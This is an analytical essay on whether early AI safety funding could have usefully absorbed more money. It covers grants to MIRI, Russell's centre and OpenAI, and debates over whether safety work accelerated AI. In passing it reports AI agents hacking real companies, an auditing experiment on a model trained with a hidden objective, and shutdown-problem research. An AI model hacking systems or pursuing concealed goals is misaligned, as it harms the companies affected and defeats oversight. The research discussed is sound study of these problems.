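More applicants would have helped more than extra money, but extra money would still have been useful. If doubling a budget adds 28% to the good an organisation does, each new dollar does on average 28% as much good as each existing one. This sharp fall supports the view that organisations had limited capacity to use more money. The new dollars could still be an excellent use of money if the existing ones do a great deal of good. Twenty people at the same event guessed how much more a well-informed donor could achieve with $1 billion than with $100 million, across all the causes they cared about. Their median answer was 4.5 times as much,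 which means the larger sum would achieve less than half as much per dollar.

None of these figures is about AI safety alone, because the organisations also worked on global poverty, animal welfare and building the effective altruism movement. Russell's centre was not among them. Of the 38 respondents in 2017, only two were from MIRI and three from the Oxford institute, while five were from Open Philanthropy. Many answered quickly, and several answered one of the harder questions backwards. The surveys are good evidence of what a small community believed about itself, but at best a rough guide to what a new laboratory or university group could have done with a grant.

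The written comments are more informative than the averages. One leader wrote that the qualified people "just don't really exist". Another estimated that raising salaries by 50% might increase hiring by about 10% and make existing staff 5% to 10% more productive, but would add about 30% to total costs, because everyone would need the same rise. For an organisation that spends $2 million a year and hires ten people, that is $600,000 a year for one extra recruit and somewhat better work from the others. A third thought enough people could eventually do the work, and that the difficulty was training them and coming to trust them.

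In his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) said that university departments already had people with the right skills for alignment research, but that they were not working on it. When he talked to machine learning professors, he found it easier than expected to agree on projects that they could do well and that Open Philanthropy considered important. Other funders had hardly entered the field.

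The two accounts are consistent if they describe different groups. Very few people in 2016 understood the alignment problem, had the technical ability to work on it, and were free to take a job. Many more had the ability but had never considered the problem. An organisation that wants to hire next month can recruit only from the small group, but a funder with five years can draw on the larger one. Karnofsky seems to have had this in mind in 2016, when he wrote that the field was doing far less work than it productively could and that Open Philanthropy might help increase the number of people in it.

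### The funder's own staff

Dewey described university research as a chicken-and-egg problem. A professor can't build a group without students who care about AI safety, students can't choose to work on it without a professor to supervise them, and neither will get far without workshops where they can meet others doing the same work. A funder has to supply all of these at roughly the same time.

A funder also has to know the people. Dewey thought that Open Philanthropy's research interests were unusual and hard to explain in a public call for proposals, so he preferred to talk at length with professors and students before deciding what to fund. He made some small planning grants to allow for these conversations. This is a sensible defence against relabelling, but it is slow. It explains his remark that agent foundations was short of money while other technical safety work also needed a great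 deal of his staff's time. MIRI already had a research programme that it could expand with more money, but to fund machine learning professors, Open Philanthropy first had to choose which ones.

Lempel had run into the same difficulty in 2015. Besides reading applications, he redesigned the budgets of about ten projects to fit a rule that Musk's money had to be paid out in equal parts over three years. He later believed that Open Philanthropy's involvement had been worth the $1,186,000, but he was less sure that it had been worth his time.

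A foundation can use money to relieve a shortage of grantmakers by hiring more of them. If a grantmaker costs $200,000 a year and finds $2 million of good grants that would otherwise not happen, her salary adds only 10% to their cost. The main obstacle is finding someone with good judgment about an obscure technical field, and the few people who had it were mostly doing the research themselves. But Open Philanthropy had the resources to make hiring a priority sooner than it did. According to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, it recommended well over $100 million of grants across all its causes in 2017 and made hiring a particularly high priority for the following year. A shortage of staff to find grants is a good reason for one foundation to spend slowly in a given year, but it does not show that researchers had no projects worth funding.

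Open Philanthropy also disliked providing too much of any one organisation's budget. 80,000 Hours noted that the foundation generally gave no more than half, although it made exceptions in AI safety. Under this rule, if all other donors together give an institute $1 million, the foundation can give at most another $1 million, however good the work is. In a field with almost no other large donors, the rule by itself keeps spending low.

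### How fast could training have added researchers?

Sciences usually grow by training doctoral students, and a simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how quickly those students could have used up money. Suppose a donor in 2015 had found 20 professors willing to supervise alignment research, and each took one new student a year for a five-year doctorate. Suppose also that each student cost $80,000 a year, including stipend, fees and some travel and computing.

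| Year | Students | Cost that year | New doctorates at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $1.6 million | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | $3.2 million | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | $4.8 million | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | $6.4 million | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | $8 million | 20 |

By the fifth year the programme has 100 students, costs $8 million a year and has cost $24 million in total. Its first 20 students earn doctorates in 2020, and another 20 do so every year afterwards. If a quarter of the graduates become professors two years later, the programme adds five supervisors a year from 2022.

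A programme like this could eventually have used a lot of money by the standards of the time, but its first year would have cost less than MIRI spent in 2016. Offering more per student wouldn't have sped it up, because the number of students depended on the number of supervisors. Twenty supervisors was already ambitious, since Russell's centre, the largest academic group in the field, started with eight professors and other senior researchers. To spend $50 million a year on students at this rate, a donor would have needed 625 students and 125 supervisors.

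The table understates the benefit in one respect, because students do research long before they graduate. Dewey expected many of the best ideas to come from students, since they would start thinking about alignment earlier in their careers and have more chance to explore different problems and approaches. He planned to offer fellowships directly to doctoral students in machine learning from the autumn of 2017. Open Philanthropy had never run such a program and regarded it as an experiment. The fellowships did not depend on any research result from 2016 or 2017, so a funder with the staff to choose the students could probably have tried them two years earlier.

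People who already had most of the training could be prepared more quickly. MIRI's workshops and summer programme of 2018 show that courses lasting days or weeks can find and orient new people within a year, although only a few at first. Someone experienced still has to supervise them afterwards. Applications to the summer programme grew much faster than MIRI's research staff, even though MIRI then had more money than it could readily use.

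Other ways of spending more would each have reached a different group. Good engineers were easier to find than alignment theorists, and MIRI wanted them by 2018, but engineers needed a project with experiments to run. Prizes could bring in people who would never apply for a job, though many went to researchers already in the field. New centres offered permanence, and *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* expected several to open or grow in 2017. It urged the community to help them recruit, because slow hiring would limit their spending however much money they had. It also expressed hope that people trained on FLI's projects would be free to join the centres when their grants ended.

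That plan depended on the grants ending at the right time. Most of FLI's awards were for several years, but FLI had to issue them as a series of one-year grants. Grantees told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan and to get their universities to approve new posts. The current round of academic grants was due to end in 2018, and *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* warned of a possible "funding cliff". A professor who takes on a doctoral student commits for about five years, so a guaranteed $80,000 a year until the student finishes may be worth more to her than $200,000 that might not be renewed.

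### The grant to OpenAI

*OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI in March 2017, paid at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI did not have to use the money for any particular project. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility with one other member for overseeing its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research to the extent that there was promising work to do.

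Each of Open Philanthropy's yearly payments to OpenAI nearly matched the $10.5 million forecast for the entire field's spending in 2017. The payments are weak evidence that the field could absorb far more money, because most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable, and Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership and not from whatever the money paid for. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing the larger grant.

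OpenAI could not have used $10 million a year for safety research at the time. At the usual estimate of $300,000 per researcher, that sum would have paid for 33 people, more than twice as many as MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain combined had working on safety at the end of 2016.

Open Philanthropy justified the size of the grant by the influence it might bring. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI could well matter far more than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred a close relationship with a leading developer to a bet on one line of research. Because OpenAI had other large donors, $10 million a year was not an uncomfortably large share of OpenAI's income. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised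 Open Philanthropy on technical questions, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister.

The grant shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to spend much more on AI risk than it was giving to research groups. It had the money and was prepared to accept a low chance of a very large benefit. But in 2017 it lacked a research group that it both believed in and thought could spend $10 million a year.

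### Adding up what the field could use

Nobody at the time made a full list of what the field could spend, but several organisations stated their needs or received grants of known size. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford expected to spend about £1.3 million (roughly $1.7 million) in 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records a $1,995,425 grant to the institute that March. The institute expected its money to last until early 2020 with three new hires and no further growth. It said that further donations would probably pay for more researchers in machine learning, technical safety and strategy, but did not say how many.

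The table below converts each amount to a yearly rate, because some are one-year budgets and others are three-year grants. Where an amount is a range, the table uses the top of it. The totals are this report's own calculation, and nobody in the field published them.

| Organisation | Sum it could use or received | Yearly rate at first | Yearly rate later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Up to $4 million a year, apart from prizes | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
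| Russell's centre | Up to $2 million in its first year, later about $7 million a year | $2.0 million | $7.0 million |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Expected spending in 2017 | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |
| FLI's 2015 competition | $6.5 million over about three years | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| **Total without OpenAI** | | **$9.9 million** | **$14.9 million** |
| OpenAI | $30 million over three years | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
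| **Total with OpenAI** | | **$19.9 million** | **$24.9 million** |

Five times the 2017 forecast would be $52.5 million a year, and ten times would be $105 million. Even with OpenAI's grant and the later figure for Russell's centre, the sums in the table total less than half of the first amount and less than a quarter of the second. Without OpenAI's grant, they total 28% and 14%.

Most of this money was not an unmet need either. MIRI spent about $1.9 million in 2017, about $2 million less than its own stated limit. Russell's centre had a founding grant worth $1.1 million a year, which left it perhaps $1 million short at first and $6 million short later. Together, the two could have used about $3 million more a year at the start and perhaps $8 million more later. A fivefold increase would have required another $42 million a year.

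The table's total is too low because it omits several sums. It leaves out the one-off $5 million that MIRI wanted for prizes and a large grant to Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, which Dewey mentioned without giving its size. It also leaves out people who were never asked for a figure and teams that had not yet formed. The first experiments on "Concrete Problems" and on amplification could have used about $3 million a year together, but neither sum appears in any organisation's budget request. The table also counts some money twice, which raises the total, because MIRI and Russell both won grants in FLI's competition.

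FLI's competition offers another way to estimate the limit. Funding all of the roughly 300 applicants at $60,000 a year each would have cost about $18 million a year. At a more realistic $200,000 each, it would have cost $60 million, slightly more than the fivefold budget, but most of the money would have gone to proposals that the judges had turned down. Taking these figures together, the field could probably have used about one and a half times its 2017 budget almost immediately, and perhaps twice as much within a few years. Using five times as much would probably have required funding many weak projects or making another grant like the one to OpenAI.

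Recipients did not have to spend money as fast as donors gave it, however. When 80,000 Hours asked leaders how they would use extra money to attract talent, one answered that they would endow chairs and fellowships. A $50 million endowment that paid out 4% a year would provide $2 million, enough for 25 doctoral students at $80,000 each. The field could have absorbed nearly five times its 2017 spending in a single gift this way. The endowment would have given professors the guaranteed long-term funding that FLI's one-year payments did not, but it would have supported no more than 25 students at a time, and only if there were supervisors to take them.

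## Would more early spending have helped, done nothing or done harm?

The field could probably have spent twice as much money before 2018, but people disagree in hindsight about whether that would have done any good. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has called it "a huge, huge mistake" that more money did not go to alignment while the field was small, weird and unproven, and he thinks no later sum could have repaired the damage. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo, who quotes the remark, is not sure which years Yudkowsky had in mind or whom he blamed, so it should not be read as a judgment on any one grant.

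### Should MIRI's foresight have earned it more?

Ngo worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and now does agent foundations research. In August 2026 he began publishing a history of the alignment field, and in the first essay he criticises Open Philanthropy for giving MIRI too little. Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments about AI risk in 2007 and made no grants on the subject for eight years. By his own later account, the lack of endorsements from impressive experts mattered most to him. Ngo argues that MIRI's early warnings were strong evidence that it understood the problem, perhaps too deeply for Karnofsky to appreciate. He concludes that a funder willing to accept many failures for a few enormous successes should have funded MIRI to excess. Instead, Ngo says, Open Philanthropy gave larger grants to more prestigious recipients.

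He compares MIRI's $500,000 grant in 2016 with a grant ten times as large to Russell's centre that year and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. But these grants covered different numbers of years.

| Grant | Total | Years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2016 | $0.5 million | 1 | $0.5 million |
| Russell's centre, 2016 | $5.6 million | 5 | $1.1 million |
| OpenAI, March 2017 | $30 million | 3 | $10 million |
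| MIRI, October 2017 | $3.75 million | 3 | $1.25 million |

Russell's centre initially received about twice as much per year as MIRI, but by the end of 2017 MIRI was receiving slightly more than the centre. Ngo also calculates that MIRI received less than 10% of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding in 2017. This is correct, but only because the total includes the OpenAI grant. Without that grant, MIRI's share of the sums he lists is about 27%.

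Prestige did matter. Dewey counted AI researchers' lack of interest in MIRI's theory against it, and praise from one researcher with strong credentials helped raise MIRI's grant in 2017. But the technical advisors for Open Philanthropy's 2016 review included Christiano and Amodei, who took the risk very seriously, and as a group the advisors still doubted that MIRI's research would do much to reduce it. Ngo's harsher charge, that Open Philanthropy deferred to people who did not yet take the risk seriously, is therefore unfair to that review.

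The argument from foresight also has a gap, because someone can see a problem years before anyone else and have no special talent for solving it. MIRI's foresight was also uneven. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. Ngo concedes in *What just happened?* (2026), a later essay in the series, that events have favoured Christiano's prediction of a much slower rise. Christiano also thought that developers might build general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and Ngo thinks they are now much closer to doing so. Another observer recalls failing to convince MIRI staff in early 2017 that neural networks would lead to general AI within ten years. If funders should reward good predictions, Christiano deserved at least as much funding as MIRI.

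Some of Ngo's readers went further, and one wrote that events had vindicated Amodei and Christiano's outlook better than anybody else's predictions from that time. Ngo answered that their outlook combined a forecast of how AI would arrive with a strategy for making it safe, and that the forecast could be right even if the strategy was poor. He found it bizarre to say that safety research was going well after AI agents had hacked real companies. He is right to separate the forecast from the strategy, but the same distinction weakens his case for MIRI, which was right to warn about AI but may still have chosen the wrong mathematics. The mathematician behind the early idea on cooperating programs sees little connection between agent foundations and today's AI, but left it to others to say whether the subject deserved funding.

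Wei Dai, who has written about these questions since the field's early days, objected that MIRI had made serious strategic errors of its own. Around 2013 it planned to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team, and Dai could find no clear retraction until much later. Some time after 2016, a former MIRI researcher also told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards general AI. Dai argued that a large grant in 2016 would have paid for that attempt. Other readers doubted his description of the plan. Ngo replied that the plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations.

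Ngo's reply is reasonable for the grant MIRI sought in 2016, which would have paid for more mathematicians. It is less convincing for funding "to excess". MIRI could not spend its whole budget in 2017, so a donor who gave it far more would have been trusting its judgment about what to do next.

### Was it better to wait?

In a 2014 essay on the timing of work on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that later work is usually better aimed, because people see a danger more clearly as it gets closer. But he also argued that it is easier to change a field's direction early, and that early spending on attracting and training people has more time to produce results.

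Amplification is a good example of why a funder might wait. OpenAI's book-summary experiment needed a model as good as GPT-3, so it would have failed if someone had funded it in 2017. In a passage that Ngo quotes from its first paper, Anthropic wrote that researchers across the field once had a good excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because they had no capable, general-purpose AI to study.

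In 2016, deep learning was already producing most of the gains in AI, and the systems of 2026 developed from it. The period is therefore a poor match for the symbolic AI of thirty years ago, which one forum commenter doubted would have taught anyone much about general AI even with a thousand times more research. A funder in 2016 could not have been sure that later systems would build on deep learning, but it could not have assumed that everything would change either.

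One of Ngo's readers noted that steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics, so scientists needed working machines before they could develop the theory. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on his friend Joseph Black's research on heat. If so, theory and engineering advanced together, and it would have been a mistake to put off either one until the other was finished.

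The case for starting early is strongest where research has to happen in sequence. This was true of the shutdown problem, where hiring fifty mathematicians in 2022 would not have let anyone skip a step. Soares and his colleagues set out the problem in 2014, the Berkeley off-switch theorem responded to it in 2016, Carey criticised that approach in 2017, and Garber and colleagues extended the model in 2024.

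The first three steps took about three years, and the next took seven. Yet the 2024 paper doesn't appear to rely on any tool that was unavailable in 2018. A few more researchers could probably have reached its results sooner, though developers might still not have used them.

Early funding also pays to train people who later lead the field. Before they joined Russell's centre, Rohin Shah was a doctoral student in programming languages and Adam Gleave worked on distributed systems. By about 2020, a colleague listed both among the prominent younger thinkers on AI risk. Shah suspects they chose machine learning because they thought it would do more good and disagreed with MIRI's approach, so funding may not have changed their minds. But the new centre gave them somewhere to do the work, and a donor could perhaps have opened it a year earlier.

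The best time to spend also depends on how scarce money will be later. Suppose a donor in 2016 can pay $200,000 for a year of research, or invest the money at 5% and spend about $268,000 in 2022. If salaries stay the same, the larger sum pays for 1.34 years of research. If better AI models also make each year three times as useful, the donor gets about four times as much progress by waiting. But this assumes that the money will add a researcher in 2022. If other donors can already pay every good applicant by then, the saved money adds nobody. If the donor had spent it in 2016, it might have brought in someone who had six years of experience by 2022.

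Open Philanthropy later had more money than excellent grants to spend it on, so the second possibility was probably closer to the truth. This is the best reason to believe Yudkowsky's claim that later money could not repair the damage. It supports spending on people more than on any particular experiment, and only if the early money would have brought in someone new.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* used a formal model to argue that the community should probably be spending more than it was. In the model, optimal spending peaked only after the most likely year for general AI to arrive, because the community was still growing. One reader wondered whether this meant something was wrong with the model, and also thought its 2% yearly discount for the risk of other catastrophes was far too high. The model gives better evidence that timing matters than it does for any particular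 budget.

A funder's patience should also depend on when it expects powerful AI. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky claims that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists, particularly in Oxford, had bad estimates of when general AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin. He believes they reached these estimates by invalid reasoning and based funding decisions on them. His main example is a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra that put the median date for general AI thirty years away.

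Yudkowsky asked readers to check his account before he built on it. His example also comes too late to explain decisions made in 2016. As Karnofsky said, his estimate in 2016 was already high enough to justify early spending.

### Did safety research speed up AI?

More money might also have made things worse. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that people who described their work as alignment research did much to start the AI race. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to scale up language models, partly because he thought safety research needed models that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. He then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 processors. OpenAI later made ChatGPT by combining techniques from InstructGPT, which grew out of Christiano's work on human feedback, with code from a web-browsing model.

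The same ideas spread to other companies. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model in 2020 and then led work on a chatbot trained with human feedback. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had not expected the method to work, but later said a real chatbot needed it. Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded after leaving OpenAI, introduced a predecessor of its Claude models in a paper about alignment.

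Ngo is not confident that faster progress has been bad for the world. He complains that people who wanted alignment to advance faster than AI in general achieved the opposite, and that the rest of the field failed to hold them to account.

henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, makes a similar charge and compares the researchers with Leo Szilard, the physicist who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard first tried to keep the idea quiet, and urged the United States to build the bomb only when he thought Germany was building one. henryaj suggests that AI safety researchers should have tried secrecy first too, since it isn't obvious that anyone else was then pouring millions of dollars into language models. He admits that all of it might have happened anyway. He also gives Christiano and Amodei too much credit, or blame, by saying that they co-invented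 learning from human feedback, which is older than their work.

In 2023, Christiano defended the research on human feedback. He had justified it as a first step towards ways of supervising AI on harder tasks, and he did not think it had been very important for ChatGPT. He believed ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate examples of good conversation.

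Ngo finds this implausible and points to people's preference for a small InstructGPT model over the far larger GPT-3. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Ngo adds that the larger model had learned from human-written examples, but OpenAI wrote only "GPT-3" when reporting the result. If that was the original model, the comparison doesn't show how well imitation alone would have worked. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, also told him that the result was probably exaggerated because InstructGPT had trained against the judgments of hired labellers.

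Ngo's other example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which he says was not trained with human feedback and gave fairly unhinged answers. This suggests that training with human feedback made chatbots more pleasant to use, but it does not show how long companies would have taken to find another way to do this.

Christiano also argued that holding back would create an "overhang", progress that developers could make very quickly once they noticed it was possible. Suppose developers spend $10 million on their largest training run in 2020 and increase that tenfold every two years, reaching $10 billion in 2026. Suppose instead that nobody notices what language models can do until 2024, when the first $10 million run takes place. If investors rush in and close the gap within two years, the $10 billion model still arrives in 2026, after a much more sudden rise. If they need four years,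 because chip factories and power stations take time to build, it arrives in 2028 and safety researchers gain two years.

The argument therefore depends on how completely developers would catch up. Ngo thinks the simplest assumption is that things take time, so an early start lets people get further. He adds that safety researchers found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, which left almost nothing to slow progress later. He is persuasive about the general pattern, but Christiano might still be right about a particular method if it was cheap and obvious enough for others to copy within months.

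Philanthropy's clearest link to the race is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Ngo estimates that it made up over 20% of all the charitable money OpenAI ever received. He relies on a TechCrunch report that donors gave only $133 million of the $1 billion they had pledged, which puts the grant's share at 22.6%. One yearly payment of $10 million would also have covered almost a third of OpenAI's expenses in 2017. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, about a quarter of its expenses, which implies a total of roughly $32 million.

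His estimate is therefore sound if TechCrunch's figure is right, but it doesn't show that the grant caused a fifth of what OpenAI did. By the time OpenAI trained GPT-3, Microsoft had invested in the company and was supplying the computer. Without Open Philanthropy, OpenAI might have found another donor or grown more slowly for a few years. Still, the largest grant of the period went to an organisation whose later products did more than almost anything else to speed up AI, which is a reason to doubt that more safety spending would have made the world safer.

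Other grants carried less of this risk. More money for shutdown theorems or small test worlds would not have produced ChatGPT, though a second team working on human feedback might have hastened it if Ngo is right about the method's importance. Even theory can have unexpected uses, as Soares feared when MIRI stopped publishing most of its work. One of Ngo's readers suggested that expected utility theory helped make reward a meaningful concept and so may have sped up reinforcement learning. Ngo accepted that he still had to explain why agent foundations would help alignment more than it helped AI in general.

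Harm didn't always require much money. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel at an event that Thiel and MIRI hosted together. Thiel, whose venture capital firm invested in DeepMind, later said that Yudkowsky's endorsement had meant a lot. An introduction like that costs almost nothing, so a smaller safety budget would not necessarily have prevented it.

Withholding ideas hurts the researchers who do it. One of them replied to Ngo that in early 2023 his group in Prague had discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them room to think in writing. The group published none of these ideas, and then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team objected that restricting which questions researchers may ask is bad for science. Funders could address the staffing and money problems by supporting groups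 that withhold ideas, though they would have to trust those groups about what had gone unpublished.

### Does being right about AI mean the work paid off?

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism conference and was surprised at how much of it was about AI. He wrote in Vox that he worried speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could do great good for poor people and animals. In 2026 he wrote that he had been obviously wrong. He had assumed that more computer scientists and large institutions would already be preparing for AI if it were going to matter so much, and he had distrusted any argument that needed several leaps of imagination.

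Matthews now works for Open Philanthropy, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he names people he met at the conference who went on to do important work. Chris Olah more or less founded the field that tries to explain how neural networks work internally. Amanda Askell shapes the character of Anthropic's Claude. Buck Shlegeris, who worked with Christiano on the first test of amplification, founded the safety group Redwood Research.

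One reader replied that people can be right about AI's progress without having made AI any safer. He granted that he had badly underestimated AI himself, but he could not name a breakthrough in alignment by MIRI or Redwood. He thought companies would have studied the insides of their models anyway, because customers do not want a black box. Films such as *The Terminator* had also made the danger familiar long before any safety group did.

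Matthews's defenders listed the institutes, training programmes and independent testing groups that the movement had helped to create. Another reader pointed out that the sceptic was asking what these had achieved, not whether they existed. A better answer was an experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden objective in a specially trained model. Three teams could examine the model's inner workings and training data, while a fourth could only ask it questions and failed to find the objective. The sceptic compared this to killing cancer cells in a dish, which is easy and is little evidence of a cure for patients. That is a fair limit on what the experiment proves, but much useful medical research also begins with cells in a dish.

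Some commenters doubt that anyone can buy alignment research the way governments buy weapons research, because it is too hard to measure. A funder would get more papers but not necessarily more safety. Others answer that even a very wasteful system would get more done than a few hundred well-coordinated hobbyists. For the work available before 2018, the measurement objection applies to some projects more than others. A donor could easily tell whether an agent had broken a vase in a simulated room, but not whether a theorem about ideal reasoners would ever help anyone build a safe machine.

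By around 2020, one Oxford researcher had come to doubt the standard arguments for AI risk. He thought the effective altruism movement had been too confident, and that too many people had deferred to one another instead of checking the arguments. But so few people were working on AI safety in 2017 that he was not sure the field had received too much money or attention. A funder could therefore reject the most alarming forecasts and still see a case for spending more.

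Another commenter pointed to a financial benefit. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, perhaps $38 billion at recent valuations, and some of this may go to causes such as global health. If that money arrives, it could far exceed what donors spent on early AI safety. But it would come from the success of a company that Ngo and henryaj blame for adding to the race, and any assessment that includes the donations has to include that effect too.

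The sceptics and the critics who allege harm can't both be entirely right about human feedback. The longer companies would have taken to develop it themselves, the more credit safety researchers deserve for the method and the more blame they deserve for ChatGPT. One of Ngo's readers accused people who defend speeding up AI of taking credit for the benefits while treating the harms as inevitable. Critics can make the reverse mistake of blaming researchers for the harms while treating the benefits as inevitable. Anyone who blames a few safety researchers for the chatbots of the 2020s has to accept that a small group, with experiments that cost tens of dollars each, could change what the whole industry built.
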